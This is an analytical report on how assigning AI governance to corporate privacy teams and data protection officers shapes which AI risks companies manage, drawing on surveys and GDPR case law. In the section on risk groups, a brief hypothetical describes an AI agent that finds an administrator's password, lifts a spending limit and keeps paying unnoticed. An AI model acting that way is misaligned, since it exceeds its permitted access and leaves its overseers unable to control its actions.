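# How placing AI governance in corporate privacy teams affects which risks companies manage

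## What privacy teams do and how they came to oversee AI

AI governance is the set of internal rules, reviews and decision rights by which an organisation controls the AI it builds or uses. For example, it determines whether a sales team may paste customers' emails into a chatbot and who must approve a new credit-scoring model. Many companies have given this work to their privacy team, which is responsible for complying with data-protection law and is usually led by a chief privacy officer or a privacy lawyer.

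Having privacy teams oversee AI has practical appeal because their staff already review new technology before it reaches customers. But data-protection law deals with harm to people through the use of their data, and an AI system can do damage without using anyone's personal data, for instance by helping a criminal break into a computer network. A company that reviews AI through its privacy team might therefore manage privacy risks carefully but give little attention to others.

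### The daily work of a privacy function

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, shapes the work of privacy teams at any company that handles Europeans' data. The company has to keep records of the personal data it processes, report breaches that put people at risk, and cooperate with the regulator. It must also write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it starts any processing likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The DPIA describes the processing, the risks and the planned safeguards.

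Much of the resulting work is routine and comes in bulk. When the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), the field's membership body, asked privacy staff to count it, they reported an average of nearly 5,000 items per organisation in 2023 (*Privacy Governance Report 2024*).

| Task | What it involves | Average number in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Data subject requests | A person asks to see, correct or delete the data a company holds on them | 2,972 |
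| Vendor reviews | Checks on suppliers that will handle personal data | 638 |
| Data processing agreements | Contracts that bind those suppliers | 498 |
| Privacy impact assessments | Reviews of new products and projects | 393 |
| Transfer impact assessments | Checks before data goes to another country | 174 |
| DPIAs | The GDPR's own form of assessment | 153 |
| Complaints | Objections from customers, employees and others | 108 |

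Workloads varied widely by industry. Consumer and retail companies handled more than 15,000 items each, while manufacturers handled about 500. IAPP calculates that the average load would occupy seven full-time employees if each item took two and a half hours. Breaches add to this work. Half of the respondents said their organisation had suffered one in the previous year, and 55% of that group said it was serious enough to report to a regulator.

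Of the work privacy teams do, their assessments of new projects matter most for AI. When a product manager wants to launch a loyalty app, for example, a privacy analyst asks what personal data the app collects, why, who will see it and how long the company will keep it. The analyst may ask for changes before launch. The condition that sends a project to the analyst is called the intake trigger, and for a privacy team it is usually the use of personal data. An AI impact assessment is a company's review of the possible harms of an AI system. Companies often adapt it from the data protection impact assessment (DPIA).

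The chief privacy officer is a manager whom a company expects to run its privacy programme, in a post that the company creates and defines. The data protection officer (DPO) is an independent adviser and monitor that the GDPR requires some organisations to appoint. Uber has both. According to IAPP's *Seeking clarity on the role of the data protection officer*, Uber's DPO works in a separate data protection office, which helps to keep the role independent, yet reports to the chief legal officer and the chief privacy officer. Companies can freely widen only the chief privacy officer's remit, and they have been doing so. *The Chief Privacy Officer's New Priorities* (2025), from the executive-search firm Spencer Stuart, describes companies turning away from the narrow regulatory specialists who traditionally held the job.

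### From data protection to data ethics

Privacy officers were thinking beyond legal paperwork well before they began overseeing AI. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, a 2011 law-review article, Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers whom their peers regarded as leaders. American privacy law then relied heavily on notice and consent, which meant telling people how their data would be used and getting their agreement. Bamberger and Mulligan found a growing emphasis on the more substantive goal of preventing uses that would violate consumers' expectations. They attributed it to the Federal Trade Commission, privacy advocates, market and media pressure, and the rise of the privacy profession.

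The GDPR then brought some algorithms directly within the privacy team's remit. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An automatic refusal of credit is the standard example. GDPR.eu's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* lists the three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. (The United Kingdom has since replaced the article with four of its own, as EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making* notes.)

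The privacy agenda widened after a scandal in 2018, when it emerged that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had exploited the Facebook data of millions of people to target voters. Some companies responded with "data ethics" programmes. Risk Management magazine's *Data Ethics* (2019) presents these programmes as a defence against three harms of large-scale data analysis: invasion of privacy, manipulation and bias. The magazine's argument was commercial as much as moral, because each harm also threatened the company's reputation.

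Between 2017 and 2019, Hirsch, Bartley and colleagues interviewed 23 managers and outside advisers for *Business Data Ethics* (2024). Most of the companies they spoke to had given data ethics to the chief privacy officer or another privacy manager. "We've become the de facto ethics team," one privacy lead told them. Colleagues brought that team questions far outside privacy because they looked like the sort of thing it dealt with. Hirsch and colleagues judge that this happened "more by default than by design", though some choices were deliberate. One company moved the work from compliance to the legal department to escape a box-ticking mindset, and one chief executive told the person in charge, "I want compliance out of your title."

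The interviewees had a practical reason for going further than the law. American privacy law generally covers only information that identifies a person, but advanced analytics can find useful patterns in data even after a company has removed the names. Consent was also a poor guide because companies often did not know what they would look for until they had assembled the data. So some companies began to ask whether a project would do harm, as well as whether people had agreed to it.

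Hirsch and colleagues followed the interviews with a survey that asked who had primary responsibility for these ethical risks, meaning which department led the work rather than contributed to it. About a third of respondents named privacy officers, and about a third named legal or compliance executives. The sample was small and far from random, with 51 responses from 246 companies, all reached through trade bodies and think tanks concerned with data and privacy, so the results on both responsibility and risk need caution. Eighty percent of respondents said their companies paid a great deal of attention to privacy, nearly half said so of discrimination, and hardly any said so of job losses through automation. But the questionnaire named only seven risks, which did not include weapons, cyberattacks or uncontrollable AI, so the answers cannot show whether anyone neglected those. Harmful use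 by customers did come up in the interviews. One company had debated whether to sell its technology to buyers with possible ties to the Chinese government, who might use it to identify Uighurs by their faces.

### Generative AI arrives

Companies were already sending such questions to their privacy teams before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. IAPP's *Privacy and AI Governance Report* (2023), which drew on interviews in six industries and on sessions with 120 privacy leaders in July 2022, found that more than half of the organisations were building AI governance on top of existing privacy programmes.

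Generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, made AI oversight more pressing because any employee could use it. In *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report*, LaLonde and Kanthasamy analysed a spring 2023 survey with more than 500 responses and found that AI governance had risen from ninth to second among privacy functions' strategic priorities in a year. In the 2024 survey, AI governance rose again while the creation of dedicated AI teams fell. IAPP inferred that companies were giving the work to existing teams.

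In practice, privacy teams come to oversee AI through a less planned process than the word "governance" suggests. Gu, who heads information security for the health company Haleon in China, describes this process in *The CISO's new privacy mandate in enterprise AI governance*. A commercial team asks whether a tool can summarise customer feedback, or lawyers ask whether one can help them review contracts faster. Someone soon has to ask what data employees will put into the tool, which is a question for privacy and security staff. The process was more orderly at the investment firms Coney describes in *A decision-rights register for AI agents in private capital firms*, where privacy teams built the privacy programme first and the AI policy followed.

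The profession has meanwhile begun to treat AI governance as a separate occupation. IAPP set up an AI Governance Center with its own training and certification. In September 2026 its managing director, Casovan, published *AI Governance Skills Framework*, which defines the field's roles and the skills each requires.

### Four groups of risk

"AI risk" covers very different problems, and a team may handle some well and others poorly. Privacy and bias harms affect identifiable people, through the use of their data or through unequal treatment. Hirsch and colleagues recount the well-known case of Amazon's abandoned recruitment tool. The company trained the tool on the CVs of existing employees, most of them men, and it learned to reject applicants whose CVs showed that they were women.

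Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. For example, a fraudster might use AI to clone a finance director's voice, then call the accounts department and order a transfer.

Dangerous capabilities are abilities of an AI system that could enable mass harm, such as cyber-offence or weapons development. A coding assistant that a company buys to fix faults in its software may also be able to find faults that would let an attacker shut down hospitals across a country. The ability exists before anybody abuses it, so it makes sense to test for it separately from watching for abuse.

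Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it, and they fail to prevent or stop it. Suppose a manager tells an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, to clear a backlog of invoices. The agent reaches a spending limit, finds an administrator's password in a shared folder, lifts the limit and keeps paying, and nobody notices until the end of the month.

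The four groups overlap somewhat. Cambridge Analytica's work, for example, was a privacy harm and arguably also misuse. Some harms, such as job losses, fit none of the groups. Still, practitioners make a similar distinction. Casovan, in *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, reports that panellists at a Brussels conference in late 2026 had to separate "catastrophic" risk from "high-risk" AI, the European Union's legal category for uses such as hiring and credit. They thought both deserved work, but there was concern that fear of catastrophe could draw attention away from the problems of systems already in use.

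### Developers and deployers

A company's options for managing these risks depend on whether it is a developer, a deployer or both. A developer builds an AI model or system, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. A deployer uses one in its own work or products, like an insurer whose staff draft letters with ChatGPT. A bank that trains its own credit model and uses it to decide on loans is both.

The insurer controls what its staff type into the chatbot and which letters go out. It cannot retrain the model, and it will rarely be able to find out whether the model could help somebody design a weapon. Casovan reasonably insists that the people who buy and use AI share responsibility for how it develops, but an insurer with no policy on weapons may be neglecting very little that it could control. The same gap at a developer would be serious.

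### Three separate claims

The charge against privacy-led AI governance combines three claims, any of which could fail without the others.

The law firm CMS gives reasons to expect that privacy-led review covers privacy and bias harms better than review under another department. Privacy staff know how to run impact assessments, already work with principles of fairness and transparency, and are used to dealing with a company's legal, IT and business sides. But good privacy work by a privacy team is weak evidence of this advantage unless companies that put another department in charge do that work less well.

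Privacy-led review may cover misuse, dangerous capabilities and loss of control less well than other risks. CMS also gives reasons to suspect this, citing heavy workloads and a lack of specialised AI knowledge, and IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report* accepts that AI brings "unique risks" that require several functions to work together. Evidence is harder to find here because companies seldom publish their internal reviews. Outsiders can more easily observe risk acknowledgement, which is a company's public statement that a given AI risk exists or matters, whether or not it describes a response. This measure is imperfect because a company may warn its investors about a risk and do nothing, or manage one without saying so publicly.

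The hardest claim to establish is that the team's location in the company causes the difference in which risks are managed. A retailer's privacy team might guard customer data and never discuss cyber-offence, while an AI laboratory's safety team does roughly the opposite. But the two companies also face different laws, belong to different industries, and differ in whether they deploy or develop AI. The retailer may even have chosen its privacy team because customer data was its main exposure, so that its risks explain the choice of department rather than the reverse. Better evidence would come from similar companies that put different departments in charge, or from a single company before and after it moved the work.

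## How many companies put privacy teams in charge of AI

Privacy teams lead AI governance at about one in five organisations and help another department with it at more than half. These estimates come from the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, which the IAPP produced with Credo AI, a seller of AI governance software, and released in April 2025. More than 670 people from 45 countries and territories answered the survey in spring 2024.

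In May 2026 an advertising trade publication reported that privacy teams lead AI governance at 67% of companies, but this much higher figure appears to be a misreading. If it were right, any risk that privacy teams tend to miss would be missed at most companies. Even the lower estimate probably overstates how often privacy teams lead.

### Leading and contributing

IAPP asked which function had primary responsibility for AI governance and which others were involved or soon would be. Privacy tied for first with legal and compliance.

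| Department with primary responsibility | Share of respondents | Privacy contributes, or will | AI governance reports to the general counsel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 22% | (leads) | 34% |
| Legal and compliance | 22% | 66% | 56% |
| IT | 17% | 72% | 2% |
| Data governance | 10% | 82% | 3% |
| Ethics and compliance | 6% | 88% | 26% |
| Security | 5% | 70% | 4% |
| All respondents | | 57% | 23% |

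Fewer people named risk management or executive leadership, and nobody named marketing or human resources. Very few organisations had a separate department for AI governance.

The percentages count people rather than companies, so a bank with two employees in the survey would count twice. The categories also overlap, since a privacy lawyer in the legal department could reasonably tick either "privacy" or "legal and compliance". Privacy, legal and compliance, and ethics and compliance add up to 50%, so lawyers or compliance staff of some kind lead AI governance at about half of respondents' organisations. Fewer than a quarter of respondents chose "privacy" itself.

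A company can give its privacy team some AI work without putting it in charge. In its 2024 report on privacy teams, IAPP found that 55% of respondents worked in privacy teams with AI governance duties, and that 69% of chief privacy officers had taken on such duties. These duties may be as small as checking whether a new chatbot will handle personal data. Reading these figures as the share of companies whose privacy teams run AI governance would overstate that share by a factor of two or three.

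The 57% in the table's last row is the share of organisations where the privacy team helps another department with AI governance, or soon will. It excludes the 22% where the privacy team leads. Together, the two figures suggest that privacy teams have or will have some part in AI governance at nearly four in five organisations.

Privacy-led programmes also involve other departments. Where privacy leads, 70% of respondents said that legal and compliance staff were or would be involved, 64% said so of IT, 62% of security and 40% of risk management. The security figure is relevant to the suspicion that privacy-led review overlooks misuse, because security staff deal with attackers every day. It is somewhat higher than the 53% for the average programme. But nearly four in ten privacy-led programmes have no plans to involve security staff, and the answers do not show whether the security staff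 who are involved consider how criminals might exploit an AI system or only check where it stores its data.

Most organisations that put another department in charge of AI probably had a privacy team they could have chosen. In the *2026 Global Privacy Benchmarks Report*, a survey by the privacy-software company TrustArc, 94% of companies with more than $50 million in revenue had a dedicated privacy office.

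Privacy's share also depends little on whether an organisation uses AI. In IAPP's survey, privacy teams led AI governance at 19% of organisations that did not use AI and at 21% to 24% of those that used it for tasks such as data analysis or automated decisions. IT teams led it at 28% of the non-users but only 10% to 13% of the users. Companies may take AI governance away from IT once they start to rely on AI, but a single survey cannot show which came first.

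### Who the leaders report to

In organisations where the privacy team leads AI governance, the most senior person working on it reports to the general counsel, the company's chief lawyer, in 34% of cases, compared with 23% across all organisations. That person reports to the chief information officer, who runs the company's computer systems, in 6% of cases, compared with 14% overall.

Who an AI governance programme reports to could affect which risks get attention. A general counsel has good reason to rank risks by the legal trouble they might cause, so dangers that no law addresses may get less time. However, two-thirds of privacy-led programmes report to someone else, including 13% to the chief executive and 10% to the chief information security officer. Only about 7% of all respondents worked at companies with a privacy-led programme that reported to the general counsel. If the general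 counsel's priorities do skew attention, the effect would be easier to find where the legal department leads, because 56% of those programmes report to the general counsel.

The IAPP thinks that the department given AI governance usually determines which executive oversees the work, but suspects that the reverse also happens, with executives putting it in whichever of their teams is most convenient. At the recruitment company Randstad, for example, the work drifted from IT towards privacy and compliance after a chief technology officer left. Moves like this would suit a before-and-after comparison of which risks a company manages, since the risks it faces presumably stay the same when an executive resigns.

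### Where the 67% figure comes from

AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?* reports that, according to IAPP's "recent research," 67% of companies give privacy teams primary responsibility for AI governance, and 48% lack the budget and resources to invest in governance professionals.

IAPP's April 2025 results do include a figure of 67%, but it measures confidence in complying with the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Where privacy led AI governance, 67% of respondents were somewhat or totally confident that their organisation could comply, compared with 52% of all respondents.

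A one-page infographic that IAPP issued with the report shows how the mistake could have happened. It gives the overall confidence figure, 52%, and then lists groups in which confidence was higher. One entry pairs 67% with the words "where primary responsibility for AI governance rests with the privacy function". Read on its own, the 67% looks like the share of companies with privacy teams in charge of AI governance, and AdExchanger's sentence uses almost the same words as the entry.

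The number could also have come from a later survey, which IAPP ran between April and June 2025. But neither *Navigate* (2025), IAPP's ranking of digital risks, nor the infographic that IAPP released in November 2025 gives a figure for who leads AI governance. AdExchanger's other statistic does come from that survey. In *Navigate*, 48% of respondents picked a lack of budget and resources as an important risk, which is also a weaker claim than saying that 48% of companies lack the money.

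Only IAPP members can read the full report on the 2025 survey. Captain Compliance's *IAPP’s 2025 Organizational Digital Governance Report*, a detailed summary by a compliance-software vendor, contains no such figure either. Its closest figure is that 68% of organisations include AI in their wider framework for governing digital technology. IAPP's *Navigate* (2026), based on the following year's survey, came out in June, after AdExchanger's article, and does not cover the question.

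The 67% figure is therefore a misreading, unless IAPP gave AdExchanger unpublished results. A jump from 22% to 67% in a year or two would have been extraordinary. IAPP's Casovan also told AdExchanger in the same article that "there isn't a consistent model yet," which fits badly with such a jump.

### Whether privacy is the "better choice"

Confidence was 67% where privacy led, 74% where ethics and compliance led, and only 36% where IT led. From these differences, IAPP infers that privacy teams and ethics and compliance teams are "likely the better choice" to lead AI governance, though it acknowledges elsewhere in the same report that there is no clear best practice for where to put the work.

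Confidence in complying with one law does not measure how many kinds of risk a company covers, so it does not show that privacy-led governance is better governance. A supermarket chain could classify its recruitment software correctly, keep the records the AI Act requires and be right to feel confident, yet never have asked whether a fraudster could use its customer-service chatbot to take over someone's account. Privacy staff read regulations for a living, so they may well prepare better for a new one, but that advantage has little bearing on whether they neglect risks outside the regulation.

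The figures are weak even as a measure of legal readiness, because people were predicting how well they would cope with the AI Act before it applied to anyone. They answered in spring 2024, and the Act entered into force that August.

The gap is also hard to interpret because IAPP's percentages include the 23% of respondents who said the AI Act did not apply to their organisation. Without them, overall confidence rises from 52% to about 68%. IAPP does not say how many respondents in privacy-led organisations gave that answer. If hardly any did, the advantage of privacy-led organisations would almost disappear. TrustArc avoided this problem in 2026 by counting only people who thought the law applied to them, and 72% of those felt prepared for its enforcement, up from 61% a year earlier.

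IT's poor result is probably partly due to IT leading more often at organisations that do not use AI. At such organisations, 46% of respondents said that the AI Act did not apply to them, so they had little reason to feel confident or unconfident about it. Where IT contributed to AI governance under another department, 60% of respondents were confident, so IT staff seem unlikely to be the problem.

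Other differences between the organisations could produce the same pattern:

- **Size.** Organisations where ethics and compliance led had 43,460 employees on average, compared with 24,565 across the sample. IAPP found that larger organisations tended to have more mature AI governance.
- **Seniority.** Confidence reached 71% where the most senior person working on AI governance was a senior vice president.
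- **Use of AI.** Confidence was also 71% among organisations that used AI to personalise services for customers.

IAPP compared these groups one at a time and did not test whether privacy-led organisations were still more confident than others of the same size, with equally senior leaders and similar uses of AI. Some of the groups were also small. Ethics and compliance teams led AI governance at 6% of organisations, so the 74% figure for that group comes from at most about 40 people.

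### Who answers the surveys

Casovan conceded to AdExchanger that talking to privacy professionals "introduces a little bias", but the bias may be larger than that. *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025* (Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde, 2025) describes seeking responses to the 2025 survey from IAPP's "global membership base". The next year, *Digital governance in 2026* (LaLonde, 2026) publicly invited people to take part and offered them insights they could use in their jobs.

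Recruiting people this way is likely to inflate privacy's share, so the 22% is more likely to be too high than too low for companies in general. Companies without privacy staff will seldom appear in the results. A privacy officer who has just taken over AI has more reason to complete a long questionnaire (the 2025 one had 74 questions) than one at a company where IT handles AI. And when several departments share the work, people tend to know their own part best, so privacy staff may overstate privacy's role.

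The bias affects the confidence results differently. Privacy officers in privacy-led organisations are rating work that their own team directs, while those in IT-led organisations are rating another team's. The gap between 67% and 36% may partly exist because people rate their own work more generously.

The IAPP's 2024 report on privacy teams and its 2025 report on AI governance both put the share of organisations working on AI governance at 77%. Both use the 2024 survey, so the later figure does not independently confirm the earlier one.

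Surveys of other groups have produced different results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review of the field, includes a survey run with McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on AI. Nearly 500 people responded between December 2025 and January 2026. Respondents said that technology, information security and compliance functions mainly ran AI governance, according to *AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG. That list doesn't include privacy, although some respondents may have counted a privacy team as part of compliance.

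The Stanford results also suggest that the 2024 figures are going out of date. IAPP's *A view from DC* cites them as showing that companies have been moving AI governance from data and analytics teams towards dedicated roles, which grew by 17% in a year. A company that creates such a role may fill it with a former privacy officer, so privacy could still influence AI governance after the privacy team stops formally leading it.

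Cisco's *2026 Data and Privacy Benchmark Study* (2026) surveyed more than 5,200 IT, technology and security professionals in 12 markets. Cisco, which sells networking and security products, paid for the study. All respondents had some responsibility for data privacy, so they too came from organisations that take privacy seriously enough to assign the work. ITPro's *AI is “forcing a fundamental shift” in data privacy and governance* reports that AI was the main reason for expanding privacy programmes at 90% of companies. This confirms that AI is making work for privacy teams, but the figure doesn't measure how many of those teams are in charge of AI.

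TrustArc tried to correct for specialists' enthusiasm by surveying 1,844 people, including executives and ordinary employees, and weighting their answers by company revenue and job role. Thirty percent called AI governance a critical priority for their privacy programme, behind the programme's budget at 38% and customer trust at 35%. Asked what had gone wrong at their companies in the past three years, 24% reported problems from adopting AI, up from 17% in the previous survey. The survey gave biased decisions as an example of these problems. Large cyberattacks were a separate option that did not mention AI, so the 24% probably does not include attacks that criminals carried out with the help of AI.

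## The data protection officer's legal role and its limits for AI

Articles 37 to 39 of the GDPR set out which organisations need a DPO, what the officer does and how far the employer may interfere. They make the DPO an attractive choice to oversee AI, because few other employees are legally protected when they contradict their employer and can report directly to the highest level of management. But every task the articles assign concerns personal data, and a DPO must stay out of some of the decisions that AI governance involves.

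### Which organisations need a DPO

GDPR.eu's *Art. 37 GDPR Designation of the data protection officer* lists three cases in which EU law requires an organisation to appoint a data protection officer (DPO). Public authorities need one, except for courts acting in their judicial capacity. So do organisations whose core activities involve either regular, systematic and large-scale monitoring of people or large-scale processing of sensitive data, such as health or criminal records. A city council, an advertising network that tracks people across websites and a private hospital would all need a DPO.

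Building or using AI does not by itself require a company to appoint a data protection officer (DPO). A small company might sell an AI tool that finds security flaws in software, and hold no personal data except its payroll and its customers' contact details. It probably doesn't need a DPO under the EU-wide rule, even though its product could help an attacker.

National law can widen the duty to appoint a DPO, and a company can also appoint one voluntarily. According to Thomas Helbing's *Designation of the Data Protection Officer*, the officer's position and tasks are the same in every case. The Norwegian lawyer Jarbekk describes a case involving the telecoms company Telenor, which told Norway's data-protection authority, Datatilsynet, that it had appointed its DPO voluntarily. Datatilsynet still held the company to the full rules.

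Many companies seem not to appoint a DPO when the law doesn't require one. Of the 588 DPOs who answered Datatilsynet's survey of the profession in Norway, *Personvernombudsundersøkelse* (2025), 135 worked for local government but only 14 for retailers and eight for industrial companies.

### Five tasks, all concerning personal data

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) quotes Article 39's list of tasks in *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023). A bank's customer-service chatbot shows what each task might mean in practice.

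| Task in Article 39 | Example for a bank's chatbot |
|---|---|
| Inform and advise the company and its staff on data-protection law | Tell the product team whether it may train the chatbot on old customer chats |
| Monitor compliance with that law and with the company's own data-protection policies | Check that the team deletes chat records on time |
| Advise on the DPIA when asked, and monitor how the company carries it out | Comment on the team's draft |
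| Cooperate with the data-protection authority | Help the authority to investigate a customer's complaint |
| Act as the authority's contact point on processing | Handle the consultation that the GDPR requires before some risky launches |

None of these tasks obliges the DPO to ask whether a fraudster could get the chatbot to write convincing scam messages. The DPO does have to consider some attacks, such as criminals using AI to break into the bank's customer database, because the GDPR requires companies to keep personal data secure. But it generally isn't a data-protection matter if criminals use the bank's chatbot to deceive people whose data the bank has never held.

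An AI system that processes no personal data falls outside the DPO's legal mandate, whatever harm it could do. *Les DPO à l'heure de l'IA* (2026) reports a November 2025 survey of 2,390 DPOs by CNIL, the French data-protection authority. Among those whose organisations used AI or planned to, 31% said the systems processed no personal data, 58% said they did and 11% did not know. The true figure for systems without personal data is probably below 31%, because generative AI was by far the most common kind, and a chatbot with individual logins processes at least the names and questions of the employees who use it. Even so, a DPO who sincerely believes a system processes no personal data has no legal reason to look at it again.

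The limits of the DPO's role may also change. CEDPO's *Omnibus Survey Report* (2026), from a confederation of European data-protection associations, covers an EU proposal to clarify the definition of personal data. If the new definition excludes data that the GDPR covers today, the DPO's mandate will shrink.

The limit on the DPO's role comes from the law, so the five tasks in Article 39 of the GDPR would stay the same if the officer moved from the legal department to IT. The law sets no such tasks for a chief privacy officer. The five tasks are a minimum, so a company may give the DPO AI duties as well, provided they do not create a conflict of interest.

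### Independence in law and in practice

Article 38 of the GDPR forbids a company to instruct the DPO on how to carry out the tasks in Article 39, or to dismiss or penalise the DPO for performing them. The DPO reports directly to the highest level of management. The GDPR's section on the role, *Data protection officer*, also requires the company to involve the DPO in good time in every issue relating to personal data protection, and to provide the necessary resources and access.

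Companies do not always give DPOs the resources and access to management that the role requires. At Telenor, a company with about 1,500 employees, the DPO spent half the job in that role and half as an associate lawyer in the legal department. According to Jarbekk's account, the faults Datatilsynet found included too little time, no separate budget and no established route to the board or the chief executive. The job description mentioned reporting to senior management, but without a routine for it, the DPO would have had to go over other managers' heads to be heard. Datatilsynet fined the company NOK 4 million in March 2025.

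In Poland, the problem was that Toyota Bank Polska had placed its DPO under IT security in its hierarchy, according to Mondaq's *Conflict of Interest and the Data Protection Officer Under the GDPR*. The bank was fined €60,000 for the breach of independence, according to a notice on the website of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities. The Polish authority, UODO, reports in *The Voivodeship Administrative Court dismissed the appeal brought by Toyota Bank Polska* (2025) that a court dismissed the bank's appeal that September. A company that moved its DPO into a new AI department under the chief technology officer might face the same objection.

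Most DPOs in Norway nevertheless feel independent. In a survey by Datatilsynet, 80% said they could largely act on their own judgement, 67% reported to the top executive or the board, and 76% said the organisation mostly followed their advice. But only 37% thought management took much interest in their work, so reporting to senior leaders does not guarantee their attention.

A lack of resources is a bigger weakness. In the French survey, 77% of DPOs worked without a team and 66% had no budget. Among in-house DPOs, 60% spent a quarter of their working time or less on the role. A DPO who spends most of the week on another job may never learn about a dangerous AI project that they have the legal right to raise with the chief executive.

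### The conflict-of-interest rule

Article 38(6) allows a DPO to have other duties if they cause no conflict of interest. The leading case on what counts as a conflict began at the German company X-FAB. An employee known as FC chaired the works council, which represents staff, and was also DPO for several companies in the group. X-FAB dismissed him as DPO in December 2017 at the request of the regional data-protection authority, and repeated the dismissal on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply. FC sued, and Germany's Federal Labour Court asked the CJEU when two roles conflict.

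The CJEU found no general ban on combining the DPO's role with others. But a company may not give a DPO duties that would lead the officer to determine "the objectives and methods of processing personal data", because the DPO has to review those choices independently. Matheson's *Two Hats Many Clashes* notes that the judgment follows earlier guidance from European regulators, which used the phrase "the purposes and the means". National courts apply the test case by case, based on the company's structure and internal policies. The CJEU left them to decide whether FC's two roles were compatible.

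German law lets an employer dismiss a DPO only for just cause. In the same judgment, the CJEU accepted this extra protection but said that national law must not keep a DPO in post who can no longer work independently because of a conflict of interest. A DPO who accepts an incompatible AI job could therefore lose the DPO post.

Some conflicts are obvious, as when the company Specer made its chairman the DPO and Poland's authority fined it (EDPB's *Polish SA*). In the harder Telenor case, Datatilsynet questioned whether an associate lawyer, who depends on a senior colleague, could also be an independent DPO, but it did not rule the combination out. It objected that Telenor had failed to separate the two jobs, because the spreadsheet describing them divided the DPO's tasks from the lawyer's with only a blank line.

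Many DPOs may already be making decisions that their role legally bars them from making. In Norway, 31% of DPOs said that they made decisions about processing personal data. *DPOs Can Wear Many Hats, But Not All* (Partene, 2025) reports that 17% of respondents to the EDPB's Europe-wide review of 2023 said that the DPO took part in such decisions. Some of these decisions may be trivial, such as how to answer one customer's request, so the figures do not show how often the law is broken. But they do suggest that companies often rely on the DPO to settle privacy questions, and companies may well do the same with AI.

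### The test applied to three AI duties

Advising on a system doesn't normally create a conflict of interest for the DPO. For example, a bank's credit team might want a model that predicts which customers will miss a loan payment. The DPO could warn the team against using purchases that reveal a customer's health and recommend that a person check every refusal, but the team would decide what to do. The risk of a conflict grows when the team hands over the whole data protection impact assessment (DPIA), because the DPO chooses the safeguards and later has to judge whether they were good enough. In Norway, 56% of DPOs said they prepared or carried out DPIAs themselves.

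Whether a DPO can chair the committee that approves AI systems without a conflict of interest depends on the committee's powers. If it decides which data a credit model may use, a chair with a vote helps determine the methods of processing. The arrangement is easier to defend if an executive takes the final decision and the DPO only runs the discussion and puts advice on record. A veto is more doubtful. Blocking an unlawful use looks like monitoring, but committees often approve projects on conditions, such as a smaller dataset or a shorter storage period, and whoever sets those conditions is deciding how the company processes data. A seat without a vote would avoid most of the conflict. CNIL found that 20% of organisations using or planning AI had an ethics committee or similar body for it, and that the DPO regularly took part in two-thirds of these. It gives no figures for how many DPOs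 chaired or voted.

A DPO who also **owns the AI strategy** almost certainly fails the test. They decide that the bank will use AI to score its customers, which sets the purpose of the processing, and would then have to review their own decision as DPO. The regulators' older guidance treats heads of IT and marketing as typically unsuitable DPOs, and an AI strategist makes many of the same choices.

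The conflict-of-interest test concerns decisions about personal data, so it hardly restricts a DPO's part in other decisions, including those about risks that privacy teams may overlook. A chemical company might let its DPO decide whether researchers can use an AI system that proposes new molecules, provided that the system processes no personal data. The CJEU did say more broadly that other duties must not impair the DPO's own work, and a heavy enough workload might do that. But the conflict rule does less to keep DPOs away from dangerous capabilities than the lack of any legal duty to consider them. Article 37 also requires expert knowledge of data-protection law, not of chemistry or AI.

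### What DPOs report about their AI work

Many DPOs have taken on AI duties before the legal questions are settled. In the French survey, 55% of DPOs in organisations using or planning to use AI said that compliance with the EU AI Act was already part of their job. Fifty-eight percent were always or often involved in AI projects, and 42% were rarely or never involved.

DPOs do not necessarily lead the work. Among respondents whose organisation had or was preparing an AI strategy, 44% named the IT department or chief technology officer among those mainly responsible for overseeing AI projects, 39% named the DPO or the data-protection service, and 29% named top management. Respondents could name more than one, so the 39% is not comparable with IAPP's finding that the privacy team has primary responsibility at 22% of organisations.

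DPOs have little preparation for AI governance. Only 27% claimed good knowledge of the AI Act, so at least half of the DPOs responsible for it lacked that knowledge. Even at organisations with 1,000 or more employees, only 36% claimed it. Among all respondents, including those whose organisations had no plans for AI, 85% had never had AI-specific training.

DPOs also tend to join projects late. Forty percent of DPOs in France had difficulty getting involved early enough in AI projects. In Norway, where the question covered any innovation or change that might involve personal data, 12% usually joined at the start and 10% were not involved at all. PwC Luxembourg's *2026 Luxembourg market survey* (2026) found that both DPOs and chief information security officers worked on AI projects, but the security officers were slightly more likely to be involved from the start.

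We cannot tell from these surveys whether DPOs neglect misuse, dangerous capabilities or loss of control. When CNIL asked about difficulties with AI projects, 41% chose assessing risks specific to AI, but CNIL's examples of those risks were false outputs, bias and a lack of transparency. It did not offer cyberattacks or weapons as an answer. The respondents may also be more engaged than most DPOs, since CNIL publicised the survey to 38,000 DPOs and about 6% replied. CNIL considers the sample representative partly because it resembles the previous year's, but the same sort of people may have replied both times.

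### Who should fill the gap

The EU AI Act creates no officer equivalent to the DPO. It places duties on organisations, which must decide who will carry them out, and DPO associations disagree about who that should be.

In December 2022, while the Act was still a draft, CEDPO argued that the DPO should stick to data protection. It feared that companies would give DPOs executive power over AI systems, in breach of the conflict rule, or make them responsible for parts of the Act that had nothing to do with personal data. It said it would be "highly undesirable" for DPOs to manage large parts of both the Act and the GDPR, and asked legislators to consider a separate AI officer with technical knowledge. It acknowledged that two people working on compliance with the same law might confuse, contradict and repeat each other.

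Another federation of DPOs, EFDPO, takes a more welcoming view. Its *AI Officer and DPO* (2026), by Rámiš and Nonnemann, two officers of its Czech member association, observes that companies use the title "AI officer" for two incompatible jobs. One is to promote AI and get departments to adopt it quickly, and the other is to check that they do so lawfully and responsibly. Rámiš and Nonnemann would give these jobs to different people. They consider a DPO who has the time the natural candidate for the second job, because most organisations cannot afford a full-time overseer.

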